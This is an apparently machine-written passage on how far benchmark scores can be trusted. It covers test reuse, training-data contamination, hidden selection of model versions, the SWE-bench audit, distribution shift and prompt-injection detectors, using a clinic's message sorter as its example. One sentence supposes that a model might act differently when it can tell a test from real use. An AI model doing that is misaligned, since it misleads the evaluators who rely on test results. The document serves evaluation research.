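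In practice, reuse seems to do much less damage than the attack suggests. Blum and Hardt examined a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. Two hundred teams had made 1,785 usable submissions, which Kaggle scored publicly on 3,600 photos and privately on 8,400 others. The public and private scores differed by no more than chance could explain. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* made the same comparison in 2019 for more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a widely used benchmark of labelled photographs, models scored lower but kept the same ranking. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to differences in the new photographs.

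Nobody has fully explained why. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that tests with many possible answers are harder to overfit than yes/no tests. Models built for the same benchmark also tend to make similar errors, so testing fifty of them gives fewer than fifty independent chances of a lucky score. Blum and Hardt suggest that developers may behave as if the Ladder were in place, because they pay attention only to clear improvements. A large test set also helps. With ImageNet's 50,000 test images, Hoeffding's margin is about 0.6 points. The clinic has less protection because its sorter gives a yes/no answer and it has only 1,000 messages.

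*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) provides the most direct measurement of how much a model's score gains when its hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate, are chosen on the test set. The study trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and tried 30 combinations of hyperparameters in each run. It chose the best combination once on a separate validation set and once on the test set, then compared the two choices on the test set. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs, choosing on the test set gained nothing in 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same combination. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, it gained nothing in only 13% of runs. In 20 of 24 pairings of a model type with a benchmark, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings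 barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set.

Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on a test set if they disclose it. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but it doesn't help a buyer with a fixed limit, because tuning on the test set can only push a score up, whereas ordinary variation can move it either way. Their results also don't cover months of adaptive development, since they tried only 30 randomly chosen combinations per run in the main experiment and 100 in a further check on one model.

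### Test items in the training data

A developer can break the independence condition without looking at a test score. Developers train language models on text collected in bulk from the web, where people post benchmark questions along with their answers. A model that has learned from those pages may recall an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this *contamination*.

Deliberately contaminating a model is easy and has a large effect on its test scores. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. A version trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks, while a version trained on about 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of the benchmarks averaged 53.3%. On one set of maths problems, the contaminated version scored 44.5%, compared with 37.5%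 for a version trained on 1.2 million clean examples.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes small models trained from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around a hundred, and the larger models gained more. Further training on fresh text reduced the gain. A question that appears once or twice in an enormous training set may therefore make little difference, although these models were far smaller than commercial ones.

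Rewording the questions doesn't reliably remove the advantage of having trained on test material. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 four-choice programming tasks. The right answer depended on an arbitrary private fact, so a model that had not learned the fact could only guess. Training on the facts raised accuracy 3.2 to 10.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing. When Singh paraphrased the tasks, the gain was still 3.2 to 10.3 points. Each fact appeared 64 times in the training data, and few real test questions depend on recall alone, so these figures may not carry over to ordinary benchmarks.

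In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) asked whether contamination changes which model scores higher. They first checked their method on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the original test questions scored about 19 points higher on those questions than on paraphrases, after a correction for the difficulty of the paraphrases. They then compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions. The two rankings correlated at 0.997, and no model moved more than three places.

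These public models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, are several generations old. A comparison with paraphrases also misses any advantage that survives rewording, and Singh's results suggest that some does. Xiao and Cheng partly address this second problem by also checking against newly written questions, where the correlation was still 0.972. The exceptions can be large, though. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat showed a 16-point gap on a set of school maths problems.

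Stable rankings help a clinic that only wants to know which of five sorters is best, but not one whose contract requires a miss rate below 2%. If leaked messages lowered every sorter's observed miss rate from 3% to 1.5%, the ranking would still be correct, but every sorter would appear to meet the contract while breaking it.

The clinic's messages are not on the web, so they would most likely leak through the test itself. If the sorter runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives all 1,000 messages the first time the clinic runs the test. The vendor could then use them to train the next version unless an agreement forbids it.

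### Publishing the best of many results

A vendor can also gain an advantage by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it tries its sorter at ten hospitals and advertises the lowest miss rate. Each of the ten tests may be sound, but the advertised figure will usually be too low, because chance helps determine which result is lowest.

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only one. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. To see how much luck alone could affect a rating, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which received 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two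 different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

The identical copies' ratings differed by less than the margin of error on either rating, which was about 20 points each way. A company that can publish the higher of two such ratings benefits from that error without improving its model.

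Outsiders rarely know how many versions a company tried, so they can't correct for that number directly. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions a company could have tried without undermining its published lead. The answer depends on how alike the versions are. Trying more versions that all give the same answers to the same questions requires no extra correction. Across the levels of similarity the paper considers, 27 related versions require the same correction as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

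They then examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, an older ranking of openly available models. In 391 pairs, given the margin of error, the lead was too small to show that the higher model was better, even if nobody had tried any hidden versions. Selective publication could therefore change the verdict on only the other three pairs.

The clinic can protect itself by drawing a fresh sample after it has chosen a sorter. Any luck that raised the vendor's advertised figure won't carry over to messages that played no part in the choice. This takes a lot of labeling, though. If one message in twenty is urgent, nurses have to label about 20,000 messages to find 1,000 urgent ones.

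### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. The benchmark consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before a human programmer repaired it. It writes a repair, which passes if the repaired code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI had released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark, with three engineers checking each problem, and removed those that seemed unfair.

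In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, it audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious defects in 59.4% of them, most often tests that rejected correct repairs. In one case the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the problem description.

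OpenAI audited problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500. Even so, a model that repaired every fault correctly could score well below 100%, and adding more problems of the same kind would not fix that.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall about each problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini produced one solution, down to the line numbers, when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled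 it from a project's release notes while working on the problem.

These probes are strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems, but they don't show how many points contamination added to any model's score. The defective tests lower scores and the leaked solutions raise them, so nobody can infer from a score of 80% how a model would do on sound problems it had never seen. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed".

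OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. The best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Some have tests that reject correct repairs, and others have incomplete tests that an unfinished repair can pass.

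### Private, fresh and rotating tests

OpenAI proposes using more tests that experts write privately, such as GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results. It concedes that this takes a lot of resources. Keeping the questions private stops them from reaching the training data through the web, but reusing the same test can still inflate scores. In Blum and Hardt's attack, the answers stayed secret, but the scores revealed enough about them for the attacker to raise later scores.

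Replacing the questions deals with both problems. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and using a new one for each round of a competition. The old set then becomes a validation set, on which developers can tune as much as they like. Some benchmarks, such as LiveBench, keep adding recent questions. But this year's questions may be harder or easier than last year's, so a change in the score may not reflect a change in the models. Some researchers have proposed collecting new questions in each round that the current best models answer incorrectly. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds.

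When a company keeps a test private, outsiders also can't check whether the answers are right or whether the cases resemble real use. They have to trust whoever holds the test, who may also be selling the model. OpenAI could find the defects in SWE-bench Verified because the problems, the hidden tests and the official solutions were all available, and anyone who doubts its audit can look at the same material.

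A test holder can reduce this problem by publishing each set of questions once it is no longer in use. Outsiders can then find mistakes, though perhaps only after people have bought models based on the scores. The holder can also let an independent reviewer inspect the current questions under a confidentiality agreement.

The clinic must keep its test secret because the test consists of patients' messages. It can still publish how it drew the sample, what instructions the nurses followed and how many messages the sorter missed in each language. It can also ask nurses from outside the clinic to relabel a few hundred of the messages without seeing the first labels or the sorter's output.

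## How test cases and real cases differ

In January the clinic merges with another practice, and the share of urgent messages written in Spanish rises from 10% to 40%. The sorter hasn't changed and last year's test was sound, but it used a mix of messages the clinic no longer receives. The kind of change determines whether the clinic can correct the old result or has to test again.

### Kinds of distribution shift

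Let p be the test distribution and q the deployment distribution. Let x be a message and y its correct label, urgent or not urgent. Either distribution can take two forms:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often a message comes up and p(y | x) is how likely that message is to be urgent. Alternatively, p(y) is how common urgent messages are and p(x | y) describes what urgent and non-urgent messages look like.

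In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer to each input does not:

q(x) ≠ p(x), while q(y | x) = p(y | x)

The merger is an example if the clinic receives more Spanish messages about chest pain, but each is as likely to be urgent as before.

In *label shift*, the frequency of outcomes changes, but urgent messages look the same as before and so do non-urgent ones:

q(y) ≠ p(y), while q(x | y) = p(x | y)

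Suppose 5% of messages are urgent in winter and 1% in summer. The miss rate stays the same because it is measured only on urgent messages, but flags are less reliable in summer. If the sorter raises false alarms on 10% of non-urgent messages, about 34% of flagged messages are urgent in winter and only 9% in summer. Nurses who find that nine flags in ten are false may stop hurrying.

The crisis detector of Swaminathan, López and colleagues had a much lower false-alarm rate in use than in its test. Label shift alone cannot explain the difference. Crises were rarer in use, but that alone would not change the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only from non-crisis messages.

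*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between an input and its right answer:

q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x)

Suppose a regulator warns that a common drug can cause dangerous swelling. A message such as "My lips feel puffy since I started the new tablets" is now urgent, even if patients send it no more often than before. The sorter's score on last year's messages stays the same until someone relabels them.

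*Missing coverage* means that some cases occur in use but had no chance of appearing in the test:

q(x) > 0 but p(x) = 0, for some x

The practice that joined the clinic has Portuguese-speaking patients, and last year's test contained no Portuguese.

*Drift* is any of these changes taking place over time. The test distribution stays as it was when the clinic collected the messages, while the deployment distribution depends on the date t:

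q_t(x, y) ≠ q_0(x, y)

For example, patients may learn that the word "chest" gets a quick reply and start using it for minor complaints. No single event would alert the staff that the test had gone out of date.

A real change often fits several of these definitions at once. If urgent messages become five times as common, a vague message such as "feeling dizzy" is also more likely to be urgent, so label shift usually changes p(y | x) as well. The definitions do not cover changes in the sorter's own behaviour, and a model that can tell a test from real use might treat the same message differently in each.

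### Correcting for a known change in the mix

If the clinic knows how the mix has changed, it can sometimes correct the old result by *reweighting* it. Let r(g) be the miss rate on urgent messages in language g. The overall miss rate in use is

R_q = Σ q(g) · r(g) = Σ p(g) · [q(g) / p(g)] · r(g)

The right-hand side is an average over the test distribution in which each message has the weight w(g) = q(g) / p(g). English made up 90% of the test and is now 60% of urgent messages, so each English message gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.667. Each Spanish message gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.1 = 4. The sorter missed 9 English and 6 Spanish messages, so the new estimate is

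(9 × 0.667 + 6 × 4) / 1,000 = 30 / 1,000 = 3.0%

The estimate has doubled from 1.5% and is now over the clinic's 2% limit.

It is also less precise. The six Spanish misses supply 24 of the 30 weighted misses, and one more or one fewer would move the estimate by 0.4 points. Statisticians describe the loss with the *effective sample size*, roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision:

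n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ² = 1,000² / (900 × 0.667² + 100 × 4²) = 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500

The formula assumes that errors are equally common at every weight. Here they are more common among the heavily weighted Spanish messages, so the real loss is greater. The standard error is about 1 point, the same as about 310 equally weighted messages would give. An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 4.9%, so the clinic can't yet be sure that the sorter breaks the 2% limit.

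To reweight, the clinic needs to know each language's new share of urgent messages. It can easily count the languages of all incoming messages, but nurses have to label which ones are urgent. The miss rate within each language must also have stayed the same. If the new Spanish-speaking patients are older, or come from a country with different words for common symptoms, the old 6% may not apply to them. The clinic could also weight by age and country, but each further division leaves fewer test messages in each group.

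When these conditions hold, the test doesn't have to match the mix in use. Suppose the clinic can label 1,000 new urgent messages and expects miss rates of 1% in English and 6% in Spanish. Testing about 390 English and 610 Spanish messages would give the most precise overall estimate, slightly better than the 600 and 400 that match the mix in use. The matching requirement of Jacovi and colleagues is therefore stricter than is necessary for a limit on the average, because known weights are enough if the test includes every kind of case.

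Weights don't help with concept shift, because the old labels are wrong under the new rule. Nurses can fix this by relabelling the old messages and scoring the sorter's outputs again, without collecting new messages.

### Cases with no chance of appearing in the test

Suppose 10% of urgent messages are now in Portuguese. Their weight would be 0.1 / 0, which is undefined, and there are no Portuguese test messages to apply it to. The overall miss rate is

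R_q = 0.9 × r(English and Spanish) + 0.1 × r(Portuguese)

and the Portuguese rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. Even if the clinic knew that the sorter missed exactly 1.5% of the other messages, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.35% to 11.35%. Ten thousand more English and Spanish messages would not narrow that range. To guarantee the 2% limit without assuming anything about the untested messages, the clinic would have to keep their share below about 0.5%.

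A single Portuguese test message would not be much better than none. If one of the 1,000 messages were in Portuguese, it would get a weight of 100, and the effective sample size would fall to about 92. The clinic could assume that the sorter handles Portuguese about as well as Spanish, but the test provides no evidence for this. It is safer to send Portuguese messages straight to a nurse until the clinic has enough of them for a test.

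### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

Evaluators can introduce a shift even when they try to avoid one. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test for the photograph benchmark, built by repeating the original procedure. The researchers took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, then picked out the photographs that showed a named object, using instructions that closely followed the original ones.

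On the 10,000 new photographs, models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate. The best model on the old test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues split the change in the error rate L into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the distributions they came from. L_S − L_D is the effect of reusing the old test, L_D − L_D′ is the effect of distribution shift, and L_D′ − L_S′ is chance. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one point at most. If reuse were the main cause, the newest models' scores should have dropped the most, since developers had more time to adapt them to the old test. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 extra points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that distribution shift was the most likely cause, though they couldn't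 rule out that reuse had lowered every model's score by about the same amount.

To see how sensitive the scores were, they built three tests from the same pool of Flickr photographs, varying only how often workers had to pick a photograph for it to be included. All three contained correctly labelled photographs.

| How the photographs were chosen | Average share of workers who picked each one | Average change in accuracy |
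|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers picked each one | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

This one choice moved average accuracy by about 14 points.

Even the version built to match the original did not match it well. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured shares were noisy. They compare the problem to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. These coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but will land heads only half the time in later flips. Similarly, a high measured share was more likely to be due to luck for a Flickr photograph than for an ImageNet photograph with the same share, because ImageNet's creators had already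 removed unclear photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each photograph. The workers picked the original photographs 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new test was harder than its makers had measured. Correcting for this difference left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop in their analysis unexplained. The clinic could make a similar mistake if it matched test messages to real ones using one nurse's rating of each message's clarity.

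The original ImageNet may also be easier than ordinary photographs. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2023) used captions alone to select 822,000 images for 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images. Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 points less accurate on the new set when every class counted equally. Accuracy fell by another 5 to 10 points when each class was weighted by how often it occurred, the same calculation used for the clinic's languages.

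Shirali and Hardt attribute much of the drop to how people chose the images. ImageNet's reviewers looked at each picture before accepting it, which favoured typical examples, so pictures of the same class resemble one another. The images chosen by caption vary more, and models did worse on the classes with more variety. A nurse who reads messages to find "good examples" of urgent ones will introduce the same bias. She may pass over the patient who mentions chest pain at the end of a request for a repeat prescription, while a random draw would be as likely to pick that message as any other.

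### Testing on whole unseen datasets

Medical researchers *externally validate* a model by testing it on patients from somewhere other than where its developers got their data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) applied the same idea to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as instructions hidden in an email to hijack an AI assistant. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. His main classifier used the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model.

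Fomin measured performance as AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On held-out prompts from the same datasets, the AUC was 0.997. He then trained the classifier on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC across the unseen datasets was 0.912.

Six datasets came with their own held-out test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on them directly. Accuracy was 1.2 to 25.4 points lower when the classifier had not been trained on any of that dataset. The held-out score was a poor guide to the size of the drop. Accuracy fell from 99.5% to 79.4% on the dataset with the highest held-out score, but only from 80.2% to 77.7% on the one with the lowest.

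One possible reason is that many of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier that recognises the style of the Enron emails, which are all harmless, can classify them correctly without learning anything about attacks. A separate classifier using the same activations correctly predicted which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time. But Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the drop. Removing 14 shortcut features he had identified barely changed the AUC, and a gap of 12.5 points remained on datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt. He tried seven remedies, including giving some training examples more weight, and none came close to closing the gap.

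Fomin cautions that a left-out dataset differs from real traffic. His method understates how much performance drops in use if the datasets resemble one another, and it can be wrong in either direction if they don't resemble what users send. It also trains a new classifier for each left-out dataset, so the scores measure a way of building classifiers more than one finished product. Still, the scores support Shen's warning about medical models: held-out messages from the hospitals where a vendor trained its sorter provide little evidence of how it will perform at another hospital.

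### Gaps in what benchmarks cover

A benchmark may contain few of the cases that its name suggests. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for about 70,000 questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A user describes a task, the tool finds the closest questions, and a language model judges whether they are relevant. For writing a function in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 74% for C++, 29% for Java and 10% for Go. A high "coding" score may therefore give a team very little evidence about how well a model writes Go.

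These percentages depend on the language model's judgement. Ten practitioners who rated search results agreed only weakly to moderately with the model on which tasks had the most relevant results. For one group of tasks, the model gave much higher ratings than they did. But Diddee and colleagues found the same uneven coverage with a simple keyword search, which suggests that their search method did not cause it.

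Benchmarks can also lack questions at some levels of difficulty. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) treat a benchmark as a distribution of questions on a difficulty scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). They estimated the difficulty of each question in 25 benchmarks from how often models of different abilities answered it correctly.

Eight benchmarks had a gap with no questions that covered at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. In AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, the five largest gaps together covered half the scale. If a model improves only on problems whose difficulty falls inside such a gap, its score may not change, even if developers rerun the test many times. Larger tests can have gaps too, and HumanEval, with 164 programming problems, had one of 0.165. The clinic's test could have a similar gap between messages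 that name a serious symptom and messages that barely hint at it.

Sun and colleagues also used a language model to rewrite existing questions at difficulty levels the benchmarks lacked. Adding three questions to each of eight benchmarks shrank the combined length of the three largest difficulty gaps by 33% on average. This method fills gaps in difficulty, but an evaluator still has to notice when a language or a group of patients is missing.

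### When rankings survive a shift

Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude from the ImageNet studies that a model's absolute score is poor evidence of how well it will do on new data, but that the ranking of models carries over fairly well. They consider rankings enough for tracking engineering progress. In the rebuilt test, the top model fell only to third place, and most others moved little or not at all. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that rankings also held on Shirali and Hardt's images.

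Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it. They trained well-known model designs from scratch on the new data, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Each design's improvement over earlier ones was also similar on the two datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt contrast this with absolute accuracy, which typically falls sharply after even small changes to a dataset.

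Rankings can hold while scores fall because every model may find the same cases harder. Let r_A(g) and r_B(g) be the miss rates of two sorters, A and B, on group g. The difference between their overall rates is

R_q(A) − R_q(B) = Σ q(g) · [r_A(g) − r_B(g)]

If A has the lower miss rate in every group, its overall miss rate will also be lower whatever the shares q(g) are, so the order can change only if each sorter is better on some group.

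Suppose model A misses 0.5% of plainly worded urgent messages and 12% of vague ones, while model B misses 1.5% and 4%. If 5% of the urgent messages in the test are vague, A has the lower miss rate, 1.1% against 1.6%. If 20% are vague in use, B has the lower rate, 2.0% against 2.8%. B's rate is lower whenever more than about 11% of urgent messages are vague.

Recht and colleagues describe a simple mathematical model in which harder photographs can't change how AI models rank. Each photograph has a difficulty τ and each AI model has a skill s. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The more skilled model is therefore better at every difficulty. If photographs become hard enough to lower one model's accuracy from 80% to 69%, the same change lowers another's from 70% to 57%. Recht and colleagues offer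 this as an illustration of how the pattern could arise and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee that allows one model's advantage to vary with difficulty. The benchmark ranks two models correctly if their true difference in performance on the intended mix, D, satisfies

|D| > L · W₁

W₁ is the average distance the benchmark's questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the intended mix. L is a limit on how fast the difference between the two models changes with difficulty. For MATH-500, a set of maths problems, W₁ is 0.164 if the intended mix is spread evenly over the scale. If L were 1, the guarantee would apply only to models more than 16 points apart, though models closer together may still be in the right order. Ten of the 25 benchmarks were at least 0.10 from an even spread. Sun and colleagues chose an even spread as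 a neutral default, so these distances don't measure how far a benchmark is from real use.

Other studies found rankings that did not carry over. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 randomly chosen designs for convolutional networks, a common type of image model, and trained each design from scratch on every dataset. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset called Insects but tended to do badly on one called Powerline. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found that, with two exceptions, a ten-point gain on ImageNet corresponded to less than half a point on the real-world datasets. In such a case, a buyer gains almost nothing by choosing the higher-ranked model, even if the ranking holds.

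These two studies and *ImageNot* mainly help a developer decide which design to train. The clinic is buying a finished sorter, so the tests of finished models by Recht and colleagues and by Shirali and Hardt are closer to its situation. But those tests cover image classifiers, and rankings of language models on related tasks can be less stable. Diddee and colleagues compared eight models on questions about Hinduism. Some of the best models on a multiple-choice benchmark ranked close to last on passage-completion questions from another benchmark. The format differed too, so subject matter alone may not explain the reversal.

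The ranking of classifiers also reversed in Fomin's results. On prompts from familiar datasets, classifiers built on two small Qwen models each had an AUC of 0.998, and one built on Llama-3.1-8B had 0.996. On unseen datasets, the Llama classifier scored 0.912 and the Qwen classifiers scored 0.845 and 0.829. A lead of 0.002 is a poor basis for choosing between classifiers when they all score close to the maximum.

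### Contracts that a ranking can serve

A ranking can support a contract that compares models, such as "this sorter misses fewer urgent messages than the others on offer" or "the new version is no worse than the old one". The evidence is strongest when the models are similar, the gap between their scores is clear, and the better model scores higher in every important group. To check the groups, the clinic can compare the sorters separately on English and Spanish messages, plain and vague messages, and messages from older and younger patients.

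As with contaminated tests, a model's rank doesn't show whether it meets a fixed limit. In Basu, Patel and colleagues' study of patients' text messages, GPT-5.5 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.7 but still missed about two-thirds of the real hazards. A clinic that chose GPT-5.5 because it ranked first would have a model that was far from safe enough to use alone.

In principle, the clinic could convert a benchmark score into a prediction for its own messages. On ImageNet, Recht and colleagues found that accuracy on the new test was roughly

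new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

But on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the multiplier was 1.69 and the subtraction was 72.7 points. Finding these numbers required testing models on the new photographs. The clinic would likewise need labelled messages from its own patients, and with those it could test the sorter directly.

An overall ranking also cannot show that a sorter meets a limit for each group, since the sorter with the lowest overall miss rate may have the highest miss rate for Spanish messages. It is even weaker evidence that a sorter meets a contract that forbids certain misses entirely, because the best of five sorters can still miss a message from a patient who intends to kill themselves.

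A clinic deciding whether to use a sorter at all must also compare options, but these are less similar. Recht and colleagues found that convolutional networks made many of the same errors on CIFAR-10, so two such networks are less likely to each do better on a different group of cases. A keyword filter and a language model probably have less in common. The filter catches every message that contains "chest pain" and misses every message that only hints at it, while the language model may catch some of the hints and occasionally miss an obvious case. Which one misses fewer urgent messages depends on how often patients name the symptom and how often they only hint at it, so the clinic should compare them on a sample of its current messages.

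## Passing only if the model can keep the contract

Jacovi and colleagues state their requirement for a trustworthy test in two forms, joined by "or in other words". The test cases should match the cases met in use, and a model should be able to pass only if it can keep its contract. A *false pass* is a pass by a model that cannot keep its contract. No test on a random sample can rule out false passes completely, because a sorter that misses 6% of Spanish messages might by luck catch every one in the test. But an evaluator can keep the probability low:

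Pr[f passes] ≤ α, for every model f that breaks the contract

Here α is the highest probability of a false pass that the evaluator will accept, such as 5%. A test can meet this condition without matching the cases in use, and vice versa.

### A bad sorter on a matched test

Suppose the sorter's true miss rates are 1% in English and 6% in Spanish, so it breaks the clinic's 5% limit for each language in Spanish. Before the merger, a tenth of urgent messages were in Spanish, which puts the overall miss rate at 1.5%, within the 2% limit. The clinic tests the sorter on a matched sample of 1,000 urgent messages and passes it if it misses no more than 20. The sorter has about a 92% chance of passing. A larger sample makes a pass more likely, and eventually almost certain, because the observed miss rate settles near 1.5%.

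The scoring rule is at fault because it checks only the average. Scoring the Spanish messages separately helps, but the sample contains only 100 of them, so the sorter would still pass about 44% of the time by missing five or fewer.

Now suppose the clinic tests the sorter on 300 urgent messages in Spanish and none in English, unlike the mix it meets in use. The sorter should miss about 18, and the 5% limit allows 15. It will pass about 28% of the time, or 0.6% of the time if the clinic allows only 8 misses. This test is far better than a matched one at exposing the fault, but it can't estimate the overall miss rate, and a sorter that missed every English message could pass it.

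Jacovi and colleagues could reply that their matching requirement applies to a specific contract. They say in a footnote that a test for discrimination against a group may differ from a test of general performance. If the contract concerns only Spanish messages, then 300 random Spanish messages match it. But three random Spanish messages also match it, and a sorter with a 6% miss rate would catch all three 83% of the time. Matching concerns only the source of the cases, while the probability of a false pass also depends on the number of cases, how the evaluator scores them and the pass mark.

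### A test that no model can pass

An evaluator can reduce the probability of a false pass to zero by failing every model. Suppose the clinic's test contains the same message twice, labelled urgent once and non-urgent once, and a sorter must agree with every label to pass. No sorter that treats identical messages alike can pass. The test then meets the condition that a sorter passes "only if" it can keep the contract, but only because no sorter passes. The clinic knows the result before it runs the test, so it learns nothing about any sorter.

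Capable models must therefore be likely to pass:

Pr[f passes] ≥ 1 − β, for every model f that keeps the contract

where β is the highest acceptable probability that a capable model fails. A test that meets both conditions, with small α and β, is a *discriminating test*.

Strictly, no sample can meet both conditions for a limit on a rate. A sorter that misses 4.99% of Spanish messages keeps the contract and one that misses 5.01% breaks it, yet they pass almost equally often. Evaluators have to leave a gap and decide, for example, that the test should pass sorters that miss 2% and fail those that miss 6%. With 300 Spanish messages, the chances of passing are:

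| True Spanish miss rate | Keeps the 5% limit? | Pass mark of 15 misses | Pass mark of 8 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | over 99.9% | 85% |
| 4% | Yes | 85% | 15% |
| 6% | No | 28% | 0.6% |
| 10% | No | 0.1% | almost 0% |

The stricter pass mark fails nearly all sorters that miss 6%, but it also fails most that miss 4%. Only a larger test can reduce both false passes and false failures.

A test that every model passes is as uninformative as one that every model fails. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has met this problem with its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it's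 getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because few of the tasks were hard enough for the model to fail.

The *likelihood ratio* of a pass measures how well it separates capable models from incapable ones:

LR = Pr[pass | the model keeps the contract] / Pr[pass | the model breaks it]

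Compare a sorter that misses 2% of Spanish messages with one that misses 6%, both missing 1% in English. For the matched test of 1,000 messages scored only on the average, the ratio is about 1.08. For the test of 300 Spanish messages, it is about 3.6 with a pass mark of 15 misses and 145 with a pass mark of 8. (The base-2 logarithm of the ratio gives the strength of the evidence in bits.)

Multiplying the odds before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. If the clinic initially thought it was equally likely to have either sorter, a pass on the matched test would raise the probability that it has the better one from 50% to only 52%, while a pass on the stricter Spanish test would raise it to 99%. This is how a test result enters Shen's trustworthiness score, the probability that a model succeeds on its contract given the evidence.

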